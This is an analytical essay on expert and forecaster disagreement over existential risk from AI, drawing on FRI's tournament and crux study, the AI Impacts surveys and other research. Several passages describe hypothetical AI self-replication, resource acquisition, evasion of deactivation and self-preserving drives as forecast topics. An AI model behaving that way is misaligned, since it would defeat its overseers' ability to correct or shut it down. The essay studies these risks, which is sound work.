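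Short-range accuracy had close to zero correlation with estimates of the various long-term risks, so FRI couldn't use it, as it had hoped, to judge whose long-range estimates to trust. People with high estimates were no worse at forecasting the near future than people with low ones. If they were filtering evidence, they were doing it only on questions where their forecasts couldn't be checked, as Karger and colleagues propose. But 38 questions make a weak test, especially as many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which almost any sensible person would have forecast well.

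### The dispute over reference classes

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, think the spread of estimates shows that nobody has a sound basis for making them. They suggest that the choice of reference class might change an estimate of a driver's accident risk by 20%. In the tournament, that choice changed the estimated chance of a large epidemic by a factor of four. For extinction from AI, the experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate.

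Forecasters have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids without having seen a catastrophic impact, because physics connects the size of an asteroid to the damage it does and small impacts are common. No comparable theory connects today's AI failures to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability without data or theory behind it is only a guess, and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on it.

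Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's organisers, has argued in answer to this general kind of objection that events that look unique usually belong to several reference classes at once. In 2015, no country had ever left the euro, but a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. A forecaster can start from how often events in such classes happen and adjust for the case at hand. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for geopolitics and agree that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they think AI extinction is much closer to unique than geopolitical events are.

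The participants seem to have had too many reference classes to choose from. McCluskey's opponents compared AI with earlier technologies, such as the internet, that had done less for economic growth than people predicted, and with 75 years of excessive promises about AI. He thought this was the wrong comparison because AI had recently gone from overhyped to underhyped. Both sides could draw on the same history, so more of it would not have settled which part was relevant.

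Another way round the problem is to break the event into steps. Hadshar cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that power-seeking AI will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Carlsmith multiplied a 65% chance that people can build suitably advanced systems, an 80% chance that they will have strong incentives to do so, a 40% chance that safe versions will be much harder to make, and a 65% chance that some systems then do damage on that scale. The result is about 14%. A sceptic who halved each number would get 0.8%. As in the earthquake studies, differences at each step multiply, so this method makes disagreements easier to locate but may not reduce them.

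FRI proposes reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict other people's forecasts, as a substitute for a track record. Its results favour lower estimates. Among the top fifth of scorers in each group, the median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% for experts and 0.088% for superforecasters. But that top fifth included only five experts. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known well. She concedes that nobody has shown that people with this skill make more accurate forecasts about events decades ahead.

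Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any track record could help with very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never answers below 1%. They calculate that, by a standard measure of accuracy, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse. That assumes the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, as people in a tournament do, a similar calculation gives about 100,000, still far more than anybody will make.

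They also expect future estimates to be more alike because evidence is scarce. Now that FRI has published the medians, anyone who has to predict other people's forecasts can start from those numbers and adjust them slightly. If a later tournament with the same scoring produced a narrower range, the participants might have learned something about AI, or they might only have read the 2022 results.

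## A search for evidence that would settle the AI-risk dispute

After months of argument in the tournament had changed few minds about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about its risks. In April and May 2023, they looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) call this an adversarial collaboration, meaning a joint study by people on opposite sides of a dispute.

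Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended or approved them as good advocates of the worried view. Because the researchers chose people for their disagreement, the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The study can only help explain why such people disagree.

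The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. At the end, the lowest estimate in the concerned group (2.4%) was still above the highest among the sceptics (2%).

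Even this small convergence owed little to the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Modest changes of mind seem to be normal in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

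Misunderstanding between the two sides, which critics of the tournament had suspected, is a weaker explanation here. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31, and they met in pairs for about 35 moderated video calls. Afterwards, each group could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately. However, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out at least one argument. It was the concerned group's first, that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

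### How the researchers scored a crux

A crux, in this study, is a yes-or-no question, usually with a deadline of 2030, whose answer would change somebody's estimate of the risk by 2100. Participants and researchers thought of about 250. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated the chance of a yes and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers then inferred the risk if the answer was no, because a person's present estimate has to be the average of the two possibilities:

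P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U|¬C)

The most useful question for bringing the sides together on the risk of catastrophe was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests models for dangerous abilities.

One concerned participant, whom the researchers call Yael, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%. Yael saw a 31.5% chance of a yes, which would raise the estimate to 30.5%. The formula implies that a no would lower it to 19.4%. The possible rise (7.6 points) and the possible fall (3.5 points) cancel out when each is multiplied by its probability, as they must for anyone whose estimates are consistent.

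The score therefore has to measure how far an estimate would move, whichever way it goes. The following formula reproduces the study's published scores:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × D(P(U|¬C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D measures the distance between a new estimate q and the old estimate p, using base-10 logarithms, and is zero if the estimate doesn't change. For Yael, D is 0.0066 after a yes and 0.0016 after a no, so the value of information is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or about 0.0032. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.234. The METR question is thus worth about 1.4% as much to Yael as complete certainty.

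The question is worth far less to Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.20%. Blake saw a 15% chance of a yes, and would raise the estimate to 0.22% after a yes or lower it to 0.196% after a no. This makes the question worth about 0.01% as much to Blake as knowing the outcome for certain.

A second score measures whether the answer would bring two people closer together. Yael and Blake start 22.7 percentage points apart. They would be about 30.3 points apart after a yes and 19.2 after a no. The researchers weight these outcomes using a 22% probability of a yes, a compromise between Yael's and Blake's probabilities (the geometric mean of their odds). The expected gap is then about 21.7 points. On the logarithmic scale used in the study, the expected reduction is 5.35%, or 1.2 points. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

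Yael has no reason to expect even that much narrowing. The expected gap is still 22.7 points using Yael's probability of a yes, and 20.9 using Blake's. Almost all of the expected narrowing comes from Blake's belief that the dangerous abilities probably won't appear by 2030 and that Yael will then worry less.

### The strongest cruxes

The table gives the median answers of the concerned group and the sceptics, in that order. The last column shows how much of the gap between a concerned participant and a sceptic the answer should close, taking the median across all 121 possible pairs. A minus sign means the gap should widen. Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person.

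| Event by 2030 | Chance of a yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% | 5.4% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% | 2.1% |
| The computing needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.30% | 23.1% / 0.10% | 1.4% |
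| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 25% / 0.10% | 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 23.8% / 0.10% | −2.0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% | −10.3% |

(Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.)

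The METR question was the best for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its quick and longer versions together. No other question was best for more than seven. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, which is a large change in log odds. But the median sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance, so it hardly affects the expected gap.

Each group's most informative question concerned the opinions of people it already trusted. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put extinction risk at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Participants probably saw a change of mind among people whose reasoning they respect as a sign that those people had seen something convincing, rather than as a reason to follow the crowd.

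The question about alignment researchers should widen the gap between the groups because the concerned participants would change their estimates in response to the answer and most sceptics would not. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% and would lower it to 15% if the researchers became less worried, or raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put it at one in a billion and would keep that estimate either way. Both expected the researchers to stay worried, so Riley's estimate would most likely move further from Claire's. Like Claire, seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not have changed their estimates.

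Explosive economic growth is an even clearer example of evidence that people interpret differently. One longer-term question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and the groups' ranges didn't overlap. But members of each group disagreed about what such growth would show. Ten of the 22 people would become more worried, eight less worried and four neither. Some thought it would be a sign of powerful AI that might turn dangerous, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI.

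The METR question had a milder form of this problem. Nearly all the sceptics thought a yes answer would be bad news, but some concerned participants thought it would be reassuring, because it would mean testers had caught the dangerous abilities in time.

### Waiting for 2030

The deadlines matter because the answers that would narrow the gap tend to come last. METR or a similar group could report the dangerous abilities at any time, but a firm no has to wait until the end of 2030. Only a no would bring Yael and Blake closer together, since a yes would leave them further apart in percentage points than when they started. The sceptics' two most informative questions can't resolve early because both depend on what superforecasters say in 2030. The second is whether a panel of superforecasters will then consider it very likely that a technology capable of causing human extinction will exist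 by 2100.

By 2030, the answers will show which side better predicted the near future. The institute leaves open how much that should support the same side's estimates for 2100. The tournament gives some reason for caution, because participants' accuracy on its early questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups largely agreed that AI would become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never".

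Sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. Many important tasks might still need people even when AI can do most kinds of thinking, much as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might develop more slowly than software, and societies might decide not to use the most powerful systems or find them too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

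At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these disasters by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

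Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one such disaster and the sceptics 30%. (The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median.) This seems to be evidence against the idea that scarce evidence widens disagreement, since the estimates are close even though people know almost nothing about the year 3000.

But the groups disagree about every period in the table, and their disagreements roughly cancel out in the total. The concerned group expects a dangerous century and then relative safety. Its medians imply a risk of less than 2% over the eight centuries after 2200 if no disaster happens before then, while the sceptics' medians imply about 25%. The total also combines very different events. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, compared with the sceptics' 0.02%.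 But the sceptics thought it more likely that people would misuse AI in ways that ruin human well-being (4% compared with 2%).

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the dispute about AI risk this century to priors, the beliefs that people held before they thought about AI. The two groups drew their priors from different reference classes. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from what happened to other species, including large mammals on most continents, when a more intelligent one arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humanity, while the concerned group thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something more intelligent.

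The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". One reader of the institute's summary suggested that the groups' roles might explain this difference better than their temperaments, because people who predict a break with the past can't rely on precedent and need a theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

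### The roots of public disagreements

Eleven people on each side is a small sample, and most of them are anonymous. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) instead examined arguments that experts and other prominent figures had already made in public. It used 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke down each guest's remarks on AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third, GPT-4.1, combined the results. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. In three quarters of the arguments, the speakers had left out steps, which the models filled in.

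Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, producing 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these pairs as incompatible. The researchers then looked for the premises on which each pair clashed and separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled.

LeCun and Yampolskiy are one such pair, with estimates of AI risk at opposite extremes. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. In the models' analysis, their dispute rests on three root disagreements. The first, a forecast, is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second, a causal claim, is whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third, classed as a matter of fact, is whether the history of countermeasures to new technology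 applies to disasters that allow no second chance. Four other disagreements all follow from the first.

If any premise were as likely as any other to cause a dispute, each type's share of the root disagreements would match its share of the premises. It does not:

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
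| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Koçak and colleagues conclude that people disagree about existential risk mainly because they have different ideas of how AI will develop and what it will cause. Differing definitions account for a small part of the disagreement. They cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support for their view that the dispute is not mainly about values.

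The low figure for facts makes sense because speakers often mention facts they expect everyone to accept. One of Yampolskiy's factual premises is that a perpetual motion machine is impossible, which LeCun is unlikely to dispute. The result for forecasts depends on how one classifies the premises. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* used four types of premise (definitional, factual, causal and moral), with no separate type for forecasts. In the current version, facts and forecasts together make up 49% of the premises and 45% of the roots, so beliefs about the present and future state of the world are slightly under-represented among the roots. The excess of causal disagreements, which has a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 17 percentage points, doesn't depend on this choice.

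The method has other limits. One interviewer chose the guests, and the reasons they give in public may differ from their real ones. Most of the pairs never debated each other, and a real conversation might have resolved some disagreements and revealed others. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments that the models extracted, but extracting an argument is easier than judging where two arguments diverge. The dispute over how far to trust long theoretical arguments also has no obvious place among the five types.

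### Agreeing beforehand on what evidence would show

Koçak and colleagues expect that people who disagree over forecasts can update their views as evidence accumulates. Evidence would resolve a forecast about economic growth, for instance, but the 22 participants would still have disagreed about what the growth meant for the risk.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of a dispute that evidence could settle. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. They differ only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they learned whether the growth had happened, about 99% of their disagreement would be gone.

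Alice and Bob agree on what the risk would be after either answer, which is much stronger than agreeing that a yes would be bad news. Most participants agreed that it would be bad news if testers found AI models able to copy themselves and evade deactivation, but the concerned group's median estimate of the risk would then be 25% and the sceptics' 1%. Evidence can still narrow a gap by luck when people disagree about the resulting risk. If the alignment researchers became less worried, Riley would move halfway towards Claire, even though Claire thinks their opinions are irrelevant. But if they stayed worried, Riley would move further from Claire.

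People may also be poor judges of how they would react to new evidence. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of political attention to AI. The concerned group also estimated the long-run risk if AI were to kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The second figure is lower than their estimate without the incidents. Before relying on an agreement about what future evidence would show, researchers could ask the same people for their conditional estimates several times to see whether the answers stay the same.

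## Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2026

The 22 participants had to imagine what evidence might arrive by 2030, whereas AI researchers in general have already seen a great deal of new evidence. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed these researchers four times between 2016 and December 2024, with largely the same questions. If they disagree about risk mainly because evidence is scarce, their estimates should have moved closer together over that period.

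All four surveys went to people who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers expanded the 2023 survey from two venues to six, and that 15% of the people they contacted took part. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that 2,052 of 19,874 people (10%) replied to the fourth survey. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old.

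### What changed after ChatGPT

In these surveys, human-level AI means that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent pairs three dates with three probabilities. The survey teams fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. The table's sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

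| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of human-level AI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third surveys. The expected date for human-level AI had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, and it then moved by 13 years in 14 months. (Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.)

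ChatGPT drew wide attention, and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI followed within months. If researchers judged risk by how easily examples came to mind, their estimates should have jumped. For the main risk question, some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others answered one of two variants, about humans' inability to control advanced AI or about the next 100 years.

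| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Mean (standard deviation), 2022 | Mean (standard deviation), 2023 | Median, latest year shown | Interquartile range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 15.7% (22.1) | 16.2% (23) | 5% | 19 |
| Inability to control advanced AI | 20.5% (26.2) | 19.4% (26) | 10% | 29 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | 14.4% (22.2) | 5% | 19.9 |

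The medians and interquartile ranges did not change between 2022 and 2023 for the two questions asked in both years. The mean answer to the main question rose by half a point. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so chance could have hidden a real change of three or four points.

Answers to a related question became more optimistic between 2022 and 2023. Respondents assumed that human-level AI would exist and divided 100% among its possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. That second drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since 559 people answered in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. Perhaps ChatGPT vividly demonstrated what AI could do without frightening researchers, because it had done little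 visible harm.

ChatGPT was better evidence about when human-level AI would arrive than about how dangerous it would be. The main risk question has no deadline, so a researcher who now expects human-level AI in 2047 instead of 2060 could reasonably give the same answer as before. An earlier date does leave less time for safety research, but how much that matters depends on what AI will do once it overtakes people, and ChatGPT provided little evidence about that. Researchers' views on it had hardly changed since 2016. In all three surveys up to 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of reaching human level, and a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive in that time.

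### The spread before and after

The spread of the risk estimates was also stable. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so an interquartile range of 19 points almost certainly means quartiles of 1% and 20%. If so, everyone in the most worried quarter gave an estimate at least 20 times as high as anyone in the least worried quarter. The question with a 100-year deadline had nearly the same range, 19.9 points, but this suggests quartiles of 0.1% and 20%, so the ratio between them would be 200 instead of 20.

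Rounding could hide small changes of opinion. But the quartiles did not move apart, which could have happened without changing the mean if ChatGPT had made half the researchers much more worried and the other half much less.

The pooling rule for yes-or-no events gives the share of total variance that comes from disagreement. In 2023, the mean estimate was 16.2%, so the pooled variance was 0.162 × 0.838, or 0.136. The variance of the individual estimates was 0.23², or 0.053, which is 39% of the total. In 2022, the share was 37%. Most of the variance therefore reflects how unsure individual researchers were. The question about long-run effects also suggests this uncertainty, since 64% of respondents in 2023 gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

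In the 2022 survey, the average forecast for human-level AI was a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. In 2023, those dates were 2027 and 2047. The gap between them shrank from 31 years to 20, but both dates were also much closer, so the forecasts didn't narrow in relative terms. Measured from the year of the survey, the 50% date was about five times as far away as the 10% date in 2022 and six times as far in 2023.

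Even the narrowing in years doesn't show that researchers agreed more, because the average curve combines their disagreement with their individual uncertainty. Grace and colleagues attribute the thinner confidence band around the 2023 average to the larger sample, not to converging predictions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends publishing the range of individual forecasts, since a single headline date hides it. Respondents may not have known how divided they were, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive.

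### Why the median doubled in 2024

In the fourth survey, the median answer to the main risk question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents' use of round numbers can explain the difference. Suppose 48 of 100 researchers answer 10% or more and most of the others answer 5%, so the median is 5%. If four people change their answers from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only 0.2 points.

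In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%, depending on which of the three wordings they saw, which implies a combined share of between 44% and 49%. In 2024, the combined share was 51%. The doubled median therefore probably reflects a rise of two to seven percentage points in the share of researchers who gave at least 10%.

Portfolio also reports that 26% of respondents in 2024 gave a probability of at least 25%. Only one in ten did in 2023, but they were answering the question about long-run effects, so comparing the two figures would greatly exaggerate the change. The 26% is more useful for estimating the spread of answers, because it puts the upper quartile for the three wordings combined at about 25%, between the 20% and 30% that the 2023 figures imply for the separate wordings. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the most worried quarter of researchers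 had therefore not moved noticeably closer to the rest.

Researchers have since had far more capable systems to judge. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews carried out in October 2026. The pollsters defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. Of the respondents, 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 4% thought it impossible. They also disagreed about whether self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, which 30% found very plausible and 8% not at all plausible.

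The poll is small, and its questions differ from those AI Impacts asked. But the researchers disagree about whether a technology already exists, even though they can all use the same systems. They have plenty of observations, so they must be interpreting the definition, or what those systems do, differently.

### Who answered and how the organisers asked

Each survey had different respondents, apart from some chance overlap, so a change in the averages could reflect a change in who replied. Questioning the same people repeatedly is the only direct way to see whether their views converge. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes one exception, a 2019 survey that went back to people who had taken part in 2016. According to the paper, it was probably the first to do so for forecasts of AI progress.

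The surveys may also miss some of the people with the best evidence. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts recruits. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes 12 interviews with such people that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. These interviews don't fill the gap, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and those who agreed tended to have views they wanted to share.

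A low response rate could have a similar effect on the surveys. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. If 30% of all researchers would put the risk at 10% or more, and they were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up 46% of the respondents. In the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare responded at similar rates. They couldn't compare worried and unworried researchers this way, because nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think. A bias that stayed about the same across surveys would distort the level of the estimates more than the change between surveys.

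The wording of a question can change forecasts more than a year of news does. In 2023, the organisers randomly assigned respondents to two versions of the question about human-level AI. One group named the years by which they would give it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other gave its probability by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift that followed the release of ChatGPT.

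The risk questions also have a framing problem. Extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the general case. Yet its mean estimate was higher in both years, by 4.8 percentage points in 2022 and 3.2 in 2023, and its median was twice as high. No respondent saw both questions, so no individual was inconsistent. Mentioning loss of control probably made respondents think of a way disaster could happen that they might not have thought of when asked the general question.

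AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes the answers to its different questions as similar, with medians of 5% except for one of 10%. All of them support its claim that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more. But the median also changed between 2023 and 2024 by the difference between 5% and 10%, so a change of that size can only be detected if the survey's wording stays fixed. When a study mentioned by Portfolio asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. Somebody who thinks extinction has a 10% chance could easily be more concerned about a problem that seems certain.

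### Familiarity with the arguments

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. To test a similar link, Field asked experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. It is central to many arguments that AI could be dangerous, but 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name, compared with 33% for the alignment problem. (The abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which doesn't fit the 63% figure.)

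Safety researchers knew the four safety ideas better than other researchers did but were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so the other researchers were not poorly informed about AI. Each group seems to know most about the evidence it considers relevant.

Field describes two camps. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Those in the first camp generally want AGI sooner and know less about alignment research.

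The camps are clusters of correlated beliefs, and many experts don't fit neatly into either. Field counted two beliefs as connected if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak. In the full sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

The survey does not show whether the arguments cause the worry or the worry leads people to the arguments, but some of Field's respondents were probably worried before they learned the arguments. Most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship, which people are more likely to join if they already think the subject is important. Arguments can also have some effect, since the Harvard audience was already worried before the talk and became slightly more worried after it.

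Researchers' estimates of AI risk barely rose in the year after ChatGPT's release, and one measure fell, although the dangers of AI were in the news and many researchers must have met the arguments for the first time. If reading the arguments were enough to change most people's minds, the estimates should have risen clearly. But hearing about an argument in the news is much weaker exposure than studying it. The small rise by 2024 is consistent with slow persuasion, but also with a change in who chose to reply to the surveys.

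### A million deaths or human extinction

Experts can also appear to disagree because surveys set different thresholds for a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts and 24 risks. For 18 of the risks, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030. This seems far more alarming than the AI Impacts surveys, whose median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance of extinction or something similar, with no deadline.

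An outcome could count as catastrophic in the Delphi study if it killed more than a million people, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is 10% of humanity, or about 800 million. Suppose an expert believes that each hundredfold increase in the death toll makes a disaster ten times less likely. If she gives a 10% chance of more than a million deaths by 2030, she should give a 1% chance of more than 100 million and about a 0.35% chance of more than 800 million.

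The 0.35% figure happens to match the AI experts' median estimate of a catastrophe by 2030 in the 2022 tournament. One person could answer both 10% and 0.35% without changing her mind, yet the two answers would look like a 28-fold disagreement, nearly as large as the 35-fold gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters on the 2030 question. The assumed rate of decline is only an illustration, and if very large disasters are rarer than it implies, the apparent disagreement would be even greater.

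Deaths weren't the only measure of harm. The level below catastrophic covered financial losses of up to $10 billion, which suggests that a larger loss could count as a catastrophe, and the experts had a separate scale for harm to human and civil rights. Many experts were probably thinking of these other kinds of harm as well, because their answers would be hard to believe if every catastrophe meant a million deaths. With 18 independent risks of 10% each, the chance of at least one such catastrophe within five years would be 85%, though the true figure would be lower because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped to make a bioweapon could belong to two categories.

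*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the same level of severity may not mean the same thing on each scale. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two experts who expected the same future could therefore give different probabilities of catastrophe if one counted deaths and the other considered rights.

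## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025-2026

Unlike AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys the same group of AI experts each time. It has done so roughly once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the group, which FRI calls LEAP. At launch it had 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys.

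Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions. In the first three waves, the typical expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the typical superforecaster spent 90. FRI pays experts up to $2,000 a year and gives prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. Even so, the number of completed surveys fell 23% between the first and second waves and another 4% between the second and third. Comparisons over time therefore have to follow the people who stayed, who may not be typical of everyone who joined.

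### Disagreement and individual uncertainty

Many questions are about quantities, such as the share of US working hours in which people will use generative AI. Each expert gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for each quantity. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's answers, pool the curves and split the pooled variance into disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert. Across all such questions in the first three waves, disagreement accounts for 51% of the variance and individual uncertainty for 49%.

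Disagreement is a much smaller part of the total in the European Central Bank's survey than in LEAP, at 27% for inflation a year ahead. A typical forecaster's mean in the bank's survey is about 0.6 of her own standard deviations from the panel's average, compared with about 1 in LEAP. The comparison is rough because many of LEAP's questions are about events much further in the future.

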